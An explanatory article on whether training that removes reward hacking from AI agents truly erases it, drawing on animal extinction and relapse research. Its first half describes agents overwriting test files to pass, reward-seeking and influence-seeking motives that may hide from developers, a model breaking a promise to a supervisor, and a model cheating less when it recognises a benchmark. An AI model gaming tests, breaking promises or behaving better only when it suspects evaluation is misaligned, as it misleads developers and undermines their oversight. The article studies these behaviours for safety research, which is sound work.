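# Correcting entrenched reward-seeking behaviour in trained AI agents: does the correction last?

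## What is an entrenched reward-seeking habit in a trained agent?

Developers train many AI agents by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and developers often notice it only after the agent has practised the trick over many training steps. They can then train the agent further to get rid of the trick, but it is an open question whether this removes it for good or only hides it. Addiction researchers face a similar question, because people and animals also drop a habit when it is no longer rewarded and later take it up again.

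Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security firm Gray Swan, lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that these rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

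### How a score turns into behaviour

Suppose a developer gives a hypothetical coding agent a broken function that converts dates between time zones, along with a file of tests that the function must pass. After each attempt, a script runs the tests and gives the agent a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. On most attempts, the agent edits the function but fails to fix it. On one attempt, it replaces the contents of the test file with a line that always passes, and receives a reward of 1.

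The script's score is the proxy reward, the score that training uses. The true reward is the result the developer wanted, a function that converts dates. Overwriting the tests is an exploit, a way of getting reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) expresses the same split by writing the training reward as the sum of a part that rewards the wanted behaviour and a part that rewards the unwanted behaviour. The trainer has access only to the total.

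A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, and so to every possible attempt at the date task. Reinforcement learning (RL) samples some attempts, scores them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the better-scoring attempts more probable. GRPO, a widely used version, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group:

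advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the date agent makes eight attempts, of which seven fail honestly and one overwrites the test file. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the overwrite gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. The update strengthens the exploit and weakens honest attempts that may have been nearly right, so the next group will probably contain more overwrites. Once all eight attempts overwrite the file, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer change the agent's behaviour. A later correction can stall for the same reason.

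*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a similar case in two small language models trained on programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing all the unit tests earned 3 more. When they could rewrite the tests, the models tried to do so within the first ten or so steps, but they mostly failed because their own code could not pass the new tests they wrote. They gradually went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that pass trivially, and that version of the exploit dominated the rest of training.

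A rising training score does not reveal any of this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward included separate points for various behaviours on top of the points for a correct answer. By step 1302 the reward was still rising while accuracy fell, and only accuracy on held-out questions revealed the problem.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two main sources of exploits, though it grants that the boundary is fuzzy. The first is a flawed scoring rule. For example, the date agent could leave the test file alone and write a function containing only the expected answers, which would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. The second is a reasonable rule in an environment with a hole in it, such as a test file that the agent can edit. A developer can fix the first by changing what earns reward and the second by locking the file, but neither fix changes what the agent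 has already learned.

### The other training methods

A correction is any training that a developer applies to remove an exploit the agent has already learned. Options include RL with a better reward and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the developer's example answers word by word. For the date agent, these examples would be transcripts in which somebody repairs the function and leaves the tests alone. SFT can also introduce exploits if its examples contain them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed that tracks cheating and true reward separately, filtering exploits out of the SFT examples kept cheating near zero throughout the RL that followed.

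DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't need the model to generate new answers during training. Unlearning is a looser term for training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour, often by lowering the probability of the unwanted outputs while trying to preserve the model's other knowledge and behaviour.

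To compare corrections, researchers need a model whose fault they know in advance. They build one and call it a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with an equal share of harmless examples. On 150 new tasks that invited cheating, the trained model scored 63.5 out of 100 on a hacking scale, compared with 20.9 for the original. A model organism may differ from a model that found exploits on its own during a long RL run, so results from model organisms may not apply to such models.

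Researchers also worry that exploits could lead to emergent misalignment, which is broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained only to cheat on code might start giving deceptive answers in conversations unrelated to code.

### Habit, tendency and motive

People use "reward-seeking" to mean at least three things. The simplest is a habit, a fixed routine triggered by a familiar situation. The date agent overwrites a test file whenever it finds one, much as a driver might turn towards the office on a Saturday. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests and never reasons about reward.

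A tendency to exploit is wider, because an agent that has one will look for some other weakness when the test file is locked, including kinds it has never met. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, shows that the same training can leave one model with such a tendency and another largely without it. The group fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones, so they had about the same ability to cheat. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

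An agent may instead have a reward-seeking motive, meaning that it has some representation of what is scoring it and chooses the actions it believes will score well. It may behave perfectly for months, as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "reward-seeking" for this case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition covers both agents that seek approval as an end in itself and agents that seek it to protect some further aim, such as avoiding modification.

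Reward is only one thing such a motive could aim at. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, uses "fitness-seeking" for the whole family of motives aimed at doing well in the selection process that training amounts to. One member wants reward on the current episode. Another wants a high return on each single action, where the return is the sum of rewards from that point on, with later rewards counting for less:

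Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

(γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the discount.) A third, the influence-seeker, wants to be the system the company deploys, and will give up reward now if that helps it get deployed. Redwood Research excludes rote routines, such as hardcoding test answers, from the family.

On the date task, the agents with the habit, the tendency and the motive all overwrite the test file, so they earn the same reward and training strengthens them equally. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalises this into a method for working out which actions a pattern of thought would produce, and how far those actions lead to the pattern having influence in the deployed model. The method predicts equal influence for patterns that produce the same actions. However, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour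 in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

So a developer who sees only the overwritten file does not know whether to correct a habit tied to that situation or a broader tendency. Training on that one situation might correct a habit, but a tendency needs training across many kinds of exploit, since the agent will find a way around a single patch. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) hints at how hard patching can be. It collected the flaws that a model had exploited in a learned scoring system, added about 15,000 corrective comparisons to the original 30,000, and retrained the scorer. When the model was trained against the new scorer, the proxy score again kept rising while results on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. The corrections had not covered every flaw, though this could happen without any learned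 tendency, because optimisation pressure alone will find the next weak spot.

A motive is even harder to correct. If the agent cares about the grader's verdict, punishing the overwrite teaches it that this grader punishes overwrites, so its behaviour improves but its motive stays the same. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that fitness-seekers will adapt from very little data, since they mainly need to update a belief about what gets rewarded. An unusually fast correction could therefore mean that the agent's motive has changed, or only that it has learned what the grader punishes. The earlier essay adds the worse possibility that selecting against reward-seekers a developer can spot may favour influence-seekers that stay hidden.

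Some researchers question whether ordinary training produces such motives, arguing that reward shapes behaviour without becoming the agent's goal. On this view, reward is an event in the training software that strengthens whatever computation came just before it. In the date agent, that computation might be "this file is writable, so write to it", and the agent need not think about reward at all. Reward also coincides with other things, such as the tests passing or the task ending, and selecting for reward selects equally for all of them. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most humans care much more about food and friends. Højmark and colleagues accept part of this argument. Citing the researcher Alex Turner, they note that a model can reliably collect high reward without representing reward, and they exclude such models from their definition.

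On the opposing side, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. A more specific argument for language models is that their training data describes graders and rewards before RL begins, so thoughts about them can appear early and be reinforced like any others. Redwood Research adds that a single goal which applies in every context is reinforced more often than a routine that applies in one. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how varied the training is. An agent trained only on date functions can succeed with a crude routine, but across thousands of differently graded tasks, working out what the grader rewards may be simpler to learn.

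Højmark and colleagues tested for the motive directly, by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents (memos, articles, transcripts) in which the grader rewards coding style A while the developer prefers style B, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then measured:

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader wants A − rate of style A when the grader wants B

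The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that serves the developer, since that model moves against the grader. Across successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during RL and before any safety training, the gap tended to rise in the grader's favour. In a harsher version of the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

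This is good evidence that RL can make behaviour depend on beliefs about grading, at least on the coding tasks tested. It doesn't show whether approval was the goal itself or a means to another goal. Learning to exploit rewards also does not always produce this motive. In two models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, the average grader gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

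### When a habit counts as entrenched

A single case of a model overwriting a test file is weak evidence of a habit, because a model samples its answers and will occasionally produce almost anything. "Entrenched" should mean something a developer can measure, and there are three signs to look for.

One is a high exploit rate, the share of test cases in which the model uses the exploit, measured over many repeated samples. The measured rate depends on how exploits are detected. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three methods in *EvilGenie*, a set of programming tasks that agents can easily cheat on. They used hidden extra tests, a second language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge did very well on clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. A check for edits would catch the date agent but miss an agent that hardcoded the answers.

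Another sign of entrenchment is that the behaviour spreads to new tasks. If the agent overwrites tests only for date functions, the behaviour is narrow, however often it occurs. A developer should worry more about a result like EleutherAI's with GPT-OSS, where the cheating extended to types of exploit absent from training.

The last sign of an entrenched habit is that it persists after the reward stops. The early test-rewriting in *From Rebound to Remedy* was shallow, since the models largely gave it up within a few dozen steps of getting no reward for it. An entrenched exploit would continue through many unrewarded attempts. Persistence within a single session is different from entrenchment. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to read the solution, and an agent that had cheated once almost always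 cheated again. No training took place between games, and the agent was following its own record. Wiping the memory might have stopped the cheating, but it would not remove a habit stored in the weights.

All three signs come in degrees, and nobody has set an agreed threshold.

### Four meanings of "removed"

Claims to have removed an exploit vary a lot in strength. The weakest is that the model no longer uses the exploit on the prompts it was corrected on. For example, the date agent now leaves the test file alone when given the date task. A developer can check this in an afternoon, but the result shows very little about what changed inside the model.

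A stricter claim is that the exploit does not appear in new situations, including other programming languages, longer jobs, other loopholes, and settings that do not look like a test. Checking settings that do not look like a test matters more than it used to. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' tentative work on one environment, but a developer who tested only with that line present would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without it.

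A still stricter claim is that further training does not restore the exploit. Developers keep training their models on new tasks and for new customers, so a correction is of little use if a few hundred unrelated steps can undo it. Testing this claim requires a comparison, because any capable model would learn to overwrite tests if it were rewarded enough for doing so. A fair comparison measures whether the corrected agent learns the exploit faster than a similar agent that never had it.

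The strictest claim is that a correction has erased the behaviour, meaning that the model no longer contains what produced it. Suppression means only that the behaviour no longer appears. After erasure, an agent can still know that test files can be overwritten, and it should know this if it reviews other people's code. But it must no longer have whatever led it from finding a writable test file to deciding to overwrite the file.

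## Why do extinguished habits return in animals and people?

A rat learns to press a lever for a small dose of cocaine into its vein, and after a few weeks it presses steadily. When the experimenter cuts off the cocaine, the rat keeps pressing for a while, then slows down over the following sessions until it almost stops. Psychologists call this decline extinction. It is the closest match in animal research to removing a faulty reward from an AI agent that has learned to exploit it.

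Lever pressing is an example of operant learning, in which the reward depends on what the animal does. In Pavlovian learning, a cue such as a tone predicts an outcome whatever the animal does, as when Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food. Pavlovian responses also fade once the outcome stops following the cue. Many extinction experiments use a tone and a mild electric shock, and measure fear by the share of time a rat spends frozen. Fear is very different from reward-seeking, so applying these results to reward-seeking requires some caution. But Bouton, Maren and McNally reviewed both kinds of learning in *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Pavlovian and Instrumental Extinction Learning* and concluded that extinction doesn't depend substantially on erasing the original learning in either.

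Relapse is also common in people. *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* (Goode and Maren, 2018) cites a report that 40–60% of patients treated for drug dependence return to active use within a year of discharge. Patients differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why any one of them relapsed. With rats, an experimenter can change one thing at a time and see what brings the habit back.

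### Time passes

Pavlov found that an extinguished response could reappear when he tested a dog again after a delay. He called this spontaneous recovery and measured the depth of extinction by how long the response took to return.

To demonstrate spontaneous recovery, an experimenter extinguishes the response, tests the animal soon afterwards, leaves it alone and then tests it again. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* used this design with rats that had learned to fear a box, testing them one day after extinction and again 7, 14, 21 or 28 days after that. The early test shows whether the extinction worked. Without it, strong fear a month later could mean that the fear had never gone away.

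The return of an extinguished response can be small. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, gave rats three pairings of a tone with a shock, and the next day played the tone 24 times. One group of 16 rats got no shocks in that second session. They froze for 24% of the time during its last four tones, and for 28% when the tone played again 30 days later. A second group, which got a few shocks in the session at shorter and shorter intervals, rose from 27% to 34% on the same measure. With samples of this size, the first group's rise of four points is hard to tell from noise.

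Addictive drugs can produce a stronger effect of time, called incubation of craving. A rat that goes without the drug may seek it more after several weeks than it did at the start, even with no extinction sessions, so fading extinction can't be the cause. Incubation doesn't always occur. In *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026) describe adolescent rats whose cocaine seeking in the old drug setting grew with longer abstinence, and rats trained on methamphetamine that sought the drug strongly in the old setting, but no more strongly as withdrawal went on. Toalston, McBride and Rodd list the length of abstinence as an influence on human craving, along with the number of earlier abstinent periods and accidental exposure to the drug.

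### The setting changes

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response outside the setting where it was extinguished. The standard demonstration is the ABA design, in which the response is trained in setting A, extinguished in setting B and tested in setting A again.

A rat learns to press a lever for a drug in box A. It then moves to box B, which has different walls, floor and smell. The lever in B delivers nothing, and the pressing dies away over a series of sessions. The experimenter then returns the rat to box A, still without the drug, and counts the presses. If the rat presses much more than it did in B, the response has renewed. The experimenter withholds the drug during this test because any dose would teach the rat again that pressing delivers the drug. Without it, the extra pressing must come from something the rat kept through extinction.

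Researchers first showed context-induced relapse to drug seeking in 2002, using a mixture of heroin and cocaine. According to Marchant, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, later experiments found it with heroin, cocaine, alcohol, nicotine and methamphetamine.

An ABA result does not show what triggers the return, because the rat has both left the place where it learned that the lever no longer works and gone back to the place where the lever used to work. Two variants separate these changes. In ABC, the rat is tested in a third box, where it has had neither training nor extinction. In AAB, training and extinction take place in the same box and the test takes place in another.

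Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, tested all three types of renewal in male rats. Over 19 sessions, the rats learned that one of two sounds signalled a small amount of fluid, which was alcohol for some rats and sugar water for others. In the next twelve sessions, the extinction phase, the pumps ran without fluid. The researchers measured how often a rat poked its nose into the fluid port during the sound, minus how often it did so just before. The results below combine the alcohol and sugar groups.

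| Design | Trained, extinguished, tested | Rats responding more after the switch | Change in port visits (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A, B, A | 19 of 23 | 6.7 to 18.2 more |
| ABC | A, B, C | 15 of 23 | 0.3 fewer to 7.3 more |
| AAB | A, A, B | 6 of 23 | 6.4 fewer to 1.9 more |

The extinguished habit clearly returned when animals went back to the training box after extinction in a different one. Moving them to a third box had an effect perhaps three or four times smaller, and the data are consistent with no effect. When training and extinction took place in the same box, moving the animals to another box did not bring the habit back, and the alcohol-trained rats responded less after the move.

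Earlier studies found roughly the same pattern. Khoo and colleagues list 16 studies with food, sugar or drug rewards. All 15 that tested ABA found renewal. Only five of the 11 that tested AAB found it, and none of the three that used drugs did. All nine that tested ABC found it, although one found it for sugar and not for alcohol. A "setting" can also be an internal state, and in one of the studies the two settings were hunger and fullness.

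Extinction seems to carry over to new places better when it happens where the animal learned the habit. This is one reason some researchers want to treat drug users in the places where they take drugs.

### The reward comes back

A brief encounter with the old outcome is sometimes enough to revive an extinguished response, an effect called reinstatement. To study it, the experimenter first extinguishes the response, then delivers the outcome without the cue or without the animal doing anything to earn it, and later tests whether the response returns.

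In another experiment by Gershman and colleagues, eight rats were freezing 13% of the time by the end of extinction. The next day they received two shocks with no tone. A day later, when the tone played without shock, they froze 54% of the time. This 41-point rise is much larger than the four-point rise after a month's wait. Fear of the box probably caused some of it, since these rats also froze more before the tone began than rats that had gone through a gentler form of extinction.

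Alcohol can also bring back an extinguished response. In *Dissociable mesolimbic dopamine circuits control responding triggered by alcohol-predictive discrete cues*, rats had stopped responding to a signal for alcohol in two boxes, one associated with alcohol and one neutral. Responding rose when the rats received 0.2 ml of alcohol shortly before the signals and again during the first one, and it rose more in the alcohol box. In the drug literature, "reinstatement" has a wider meaning, often including a return triggered by a drug-related cue, stress or the old setting.

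In reacquisition, the animal can earn the reward again after extinction. As with a corrected AI agent, the useful comparison is with a learner that never had the habit. Perry and McNally made that comparison in *Naloxone prevents the rapid reacquisition but not acquisition of alcohol seeking*. They retrained extinguished rats to respond for alcoholic beer and trained a second group that had never done the task. Faster learning in the experienced rats is called savings, and it suggests that something survived extinction. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, stopped the rapid relearning but not first-time learning. Relearning therefore seems to involve something that first-time learning doesn't need.

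Extinction gives little protection once the reward returns. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Willcocks and McNally that compared rats with and without an extinction history when alcohol became available again. Early in the session, the extinguished rats responded less, but their total responding was about the same. A longer extinction phase did not significantly delay the restart. Rats began responding sooner in the original drug box than in a different box, but they relearned the habit in both.

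In a 2014 follow-up, researchers tried to remind rats of extinction by presenting a cue from the extinction sessions. The cue weakened renewal when the rats changed boxes, but it did not reduce responding when responding produced alcohol again. Testing the rats only in a new setting, with no alcohol available, would have missed this failure.

### Punishment instead of extinction

Marchant and colleagues point out that people usually stop taking a drug while it is still available, because they want to avoid the harm it causes. Few stop because the drug no longer works. To imitate this, the researchers changed the middle step of the ABA design. In box B, the lever still delivers alcohol or cocaine, but some presses also bring a shock to the feet, and the rats press less. When they return to box A for a test with neither drug nor shock, they start pressing again.

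Punishment has the same weakness as extinction because its effect is also tied to the place where it happened. Renewal after punishment has appeared when the reward was food, alcohol or cocaine.

In extinction, a rat learns that pressing produces nothing, while in punishment it learns that pressing produces pain as well as the drug. Shocks might simply frighten rats into doing less of everything in box B, so yoked controls tested this. Each control rat received a shock whenever its punished partner did, whether or not it was pressing, and it went on taking food or cocaine as before. In a different experiment with two levers, rats at first froze when either lever appeared. Over later sessions they froze less, avoided the punished lever, and pressed the safe one more.

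The brain also seems to handle suppression by extinction and suppression by punishment differently. Temporarily silencing the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in motivation, reduced the return of alcohol seeking after either one. Silencing the basolateral amygdala, which stores links between cues and outcomes, reduced the return of cocaine seeking after extinction but increased it after punishment. The same pattern of suppression and relapse can therefore depend on different brain mechanisms, at least for cocaine.

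### A rule that treats extinction as erasure

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the most influential mathematical account of Pavlovian learning. For a single cue, the rule is:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is how strongly the cue makes the animal expect the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. λ is the highest V the outcome can support, which is 1 if the reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't. α reflects how noticeable the cue is, and β reflects how much the outcome affects learning. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected.

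If αβ = 0.2 and a cue's V starts at zero, the first rewarded trial adds 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. The second adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, which brings V to 0.36. Each rewarded trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap between V and 1, so V is 1 − 0.8ⁿ after n trials, or about 0.89 after ten. When the reward stops, λ drops to zero and each trial removes a fifth of the remaining V. After ten unrewarded trials, V is 0.89 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.10.

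The curve looks right, and brain recordings give the rule some support, because the firing of certain dopamine neurons tracks prediction errors of this kind. But this version of the rule keeps only one number for each cue, so extinction erases what was learned in training. Under this rule, a rat at 0.10 after twenty trials of training and extinction is identical to a novice that has just begun to learn.

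Under this rule, none of the returns can happen. V changes only on trials, so a month in the home cage leaves it at 0.10. V belongs to the cue, so moving the rat to another box makes no difference. The rule updates only cues that are present, so two shocks without the tone don't change the tone's V. Relearning should be barely faster than first learning. The extinguished rat needs seven rewarded trials to get V above 0.8, and the novice needs eight.

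In experiments, a response that was rewarded only occasionally usually outlasts one that was rewarded every time, which is called the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. The rule also fails here, because it predicts the opposite. If a cue is rewarded on one trial in five, V hovers around 0.2, and four unrewarded trials bring it below 0.1. If the cue is rewarded every time, V approaches 1 and needs about eleven unrewarded trials to fall that far. The occasionally rewarded response likely lasts longer because the animal has trouble noticing that anything has changed. When one trial in five is rewarded at random, a run of ten failures has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the animal may have experienced several such runs during training. For an animal used to a reward every time, even a single failure is unusual.

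### Extinction as a second lesson

The main alternative is that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old learning in place. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that an animal in extinction learns a separate link between the cue and the absence of the outcome. The two links then compete to control behaviour.

The psychologist Mark Bouton added an explanation of which link an animal acts on. After extinction the cue is ambiguous, because it has meant both "food is coming" and "no food is coming". The animal uses the setting to choose between them, much as a reader uses the rest of a sentence to interpret a word with two meanings. In the extinction setting, it usually acts on the newer link. In other settings it returns to the original link, because it learned that one first or because that one is more prominent. Bouton treats time as part of the setting, so he sees spontaneous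 recovery as renewal caused by a change in time. Reinstatement also fits his account, because it occurs only if the unexpected outcome and the later test take place in the same setting.

Brain studies support the idea that the old link survives. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015) describes a group of neurons in the amygdala that kept responding to a fear cue after the fear had declined. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex needed many more trials to extinguish a fear, and switching off the hippocampus, which registers where an animal is, prevented renewal. If extinction simply wore down a single stored link, it's hard to see why the fear's return would depend on the hippocampus.

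The AAB results don't fit this account well. If leaving the extinction setting brings back the old response, AAB tests should bring it back about as well as ABC tests do. They often fail to, and with drug rewards they failed in every study that Khoo and colleagues list. The claim that time is a setting is also vague, since it can explain recovery after any delay but doesn't predict how long the delay should be.

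### Guessing that the situation has changed

Another group of theories tries to explain why an animal would form a second memory instead of revising the first. David Redish and colleagues, and later Gershman and colleagues, suggested that animals sort experience into situations they can't observe directly. When a tone that has always come before a shock suddenly comes alone, the mismatch is so large that the rat concludes it is in a different situation. It stores the new trials under that situation and leaves the old memory largely unchanged. In an experiment this conclusion is correct, because the experimenter has changed the procedure.

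These models can keep the error-correcting rule and divide each trial's learning among the possible situations. Suppose the rat attributes each unrewarded trial 90% to a new situation and 10% to the old one. The old link then loses only 2% of its strength per trial instead of 20%, so after ten trials it has fallen from 0.89 to about 0.73. By then the rat has nearly stopped responding because it believes it is in the new situation. Anything that makes the old situation seem likely again, such as the old box or an unexpected shock, brings back most of the original response.

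One recent version of this explanation also accounts for the effect of time. In it, the animal assumes that the latest situation still holds, but becomes less sure of this the longer it spends away from the experiment.

The theory predicts that if the outcome fades out gradually, no single trial will be surprising enough to start a new memory, so the learning should weaken the old one. Bouton's account doesn't obviously predict this. Gershman and colleagues tested the prediction by giving some rats five shocks during extinction at longer and longer intervals. A control group got five shocks at shorter and shorter intervals. All groups then heard nine tones with no shock. After the two reminder shocks described earlier, freezing rose from 26% to 32% in the gradual group and from 23% to 56% in the control group. Since both groups had received the same number of shocks, the order must have made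 the difference.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, gradually weakened the shocks they gave rats instead of spacing them out. They reduced the shock from 0.8 milliamps in training to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three days, then stopped it. Two weeks later, these rats froze less than rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly. In a further experiment, they gave the same weak shocks in a scrambled order and found that the benefit depended on the steady reduction. The groups were small, usually eight rats. When they repeated the delayed test in a second experiment, the difference in freezing was no longer statistically significant, although the gradual group showed less fear after a reminder shock.

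In an older study, Kehoe and White gradually reduced the strength of an unpleasant stimulus in rabbits, but the response still recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggested that a small step in intensity might feel like a large one to the animal. Kennedy and colleagues succeeded with reduced intensity, so this explanation is less general than it first looked, though rats and rabbits may differ.

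The idea that animals infer hidden situations does help explain the effects of occasional rewards. Redish and colleagues simulated an agent that told situations apart by the time since its last reward. It showed the partial-reinforcement effect, in which occasionally rewarded responses take longer to extinguish, because long gaps between rewards were already normal during its training. Building on this, Gershman and colleagues predict that if an animal treats training and extinction as one situation, an occasionally rewarded response should be slower to extinguish but also less likely to return.

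The same theories imply that the speed of extinction is a poor guide to whether it will last. A response can vanish quickly because the animal has noticed that the situation is new, and the old memory survives best in that case. Consistent with this, Dunsmoor and colleagues report that the drop in fear within a session doesn't predict how much fear returns later, either in rats or in people receiving exposure therapy.

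### A repair to the old rule

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) argues that critics dismissed the 1972 Rescorla-Wagner rule too quickly. The rule predicts that extinction erases the learned association only if the model leaves out the experimental box as a cue. Rescorla and Wagner's original paper included the surroundings as a cue and based the prediction error on the combined expectation from all cues present.

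Suppose that training in box A leaves the tone with a strength of 0.7 and the box itself with 0.2. Extinction then takes place in box B, which starts at zero. On each unrewarded trial, the prediction error is split equally between the tone and box B, so both fall by the same amount. Learning stops when their total reaches zero, with the tone at 0.35 and box B at −0.35. Box B has become a safety signal that protects the tone from losing the rest of its strength.

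The rat shows no fear in box B because the tone's value and the box's cancel out. In a new box C, the tone acts alone and produces fear of 0.35. Back in box A, the tone adds to the box's own 0.2 and produces 0.55. If extinction had taken place in A, the tone and the box would have started at a combined 0.9 and lost 0.45 each, leaving the tone with 0.25 when tested in B. Fear therefore returns most in ABA, then ABC, then AAB, which matches the order in Khoo and colleagues' data. Learning about the box between trials, which this arithmetic leaves out, would narrow the gap between ABC and AAB.

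The revision must also keep box B from losing its safety signal between trials, when the rat sits there and nothing happens. Under the plain rule, a box at −0.35 would predict less than no shock, so the absence of shock would count as more shock than predicted, and the safety signal would drift back towards zero. Paskewitz and colleagues prevent this by not letting the combined expectation fall below zero.

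The model accounts for spontaneous recovery by letting negative values decay with time while positive ones stay constant. If box B's value of −0.35 shrinks by half over a month, the net value when the tone plays there will be about 0.18. This leads to the new prediction that spontaneous recovery should depend on the setting, because the tone regains strength only where a safety signal was suppressing it.

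Safety signals alone can't explain the results of one experiment. Researchers extinguished rats' fear of two cues, each in a different box, and then tested some of the rats with each cue in the other cue's box. These rats' fear returned, although both boxes should have been equally good safety signals. To explain this, the model has to store values for combinations of cue and box, which brings it closer to Bouton's account. Paskewitz and colleagues tuned their models by hand and aimed to reproduce only which group showed more fear, so the models don't predict how much fear will return.

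The evidence doesn't clearly favour one explanation. Surviving neural traces count against pure unlearning. The weak AAB results fit the repaired rule better than Bouton's account, while gradual extinction is the best evidence that learners infer hidden situations. But Paskewitz and colleagues also explain why several procedures reduce the return of fear, by proposing that the old link weakens more when the extinction setting becomes less of a safety signal. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, a 2025 review, finds considerable evidence for both error-driven learning and the inference of hidden situations, and a brain could well do both.

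### Does extinction erase anything?

Under both the repaired rule and the hidden-situation models, ordinary extinction partly weakens the original link. In the examples above, the tone lost half its strength under the repaired rule, and the old link fell from 0.89 to 0.73 under the hidden-situation model. Before either was developed, Gregory Razran proposed in 1956 that extinction begins with partial erasure and that new learning then counteracts whatever remains.

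Spontaneous recovery seems to support this. Dunsmoor and colleagues note that it is rarely complete and that the recovered response soon fades again. Goode and Maren, who consider all forms of fear relapse together, write that fear often returns to the level seen in animals that never underwent extinction. Both statements may be true if less of the response returns after a delay than after a shock or a change of setting.

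A weak return could mean either that part of the original memory has gone or that the new learning is suppressing it more strongly. Dunsmoor and colleagues say that no measurement yet exists that can show a memory has been altered and not just suppressed. They add that one memory has several parts, such as what the outcome felt like, how intense it was and when it came. Extinction might erase one part, suppress another and leave a third unchanged, and an experimenter who measures only freezing could not tell these effects apart.

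Some researchers have tried to rewrite a memory by briefly reminding the animal of it shortly before extinction. If the reminder works by opening the old memory to change, it should have to come before extinction, but the results conflict. Millan and colleagues found that putting the reminder after extinction reduced the renewal of alcohol seeking just as well, which suggests that the procedure was only a better form of extinction. *A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking* reports that the reversed order did not reduce the renewal of cocaine seeking, which fits the rewriting explanation.

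Willcocks and McNally also tested how hard rats would work for alcohol after relearning to respond for it. Each reward required more responses than the last, and the researchers recorded the point at which each rat gave up. Rats that had gone through extinction gave up sooner than rats that had not, so extinction had some lasting effect. But they still worked harder for alcohol than rats had when they first learned to respond for it.

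## What happens when the faulty reward is removed or penalised?

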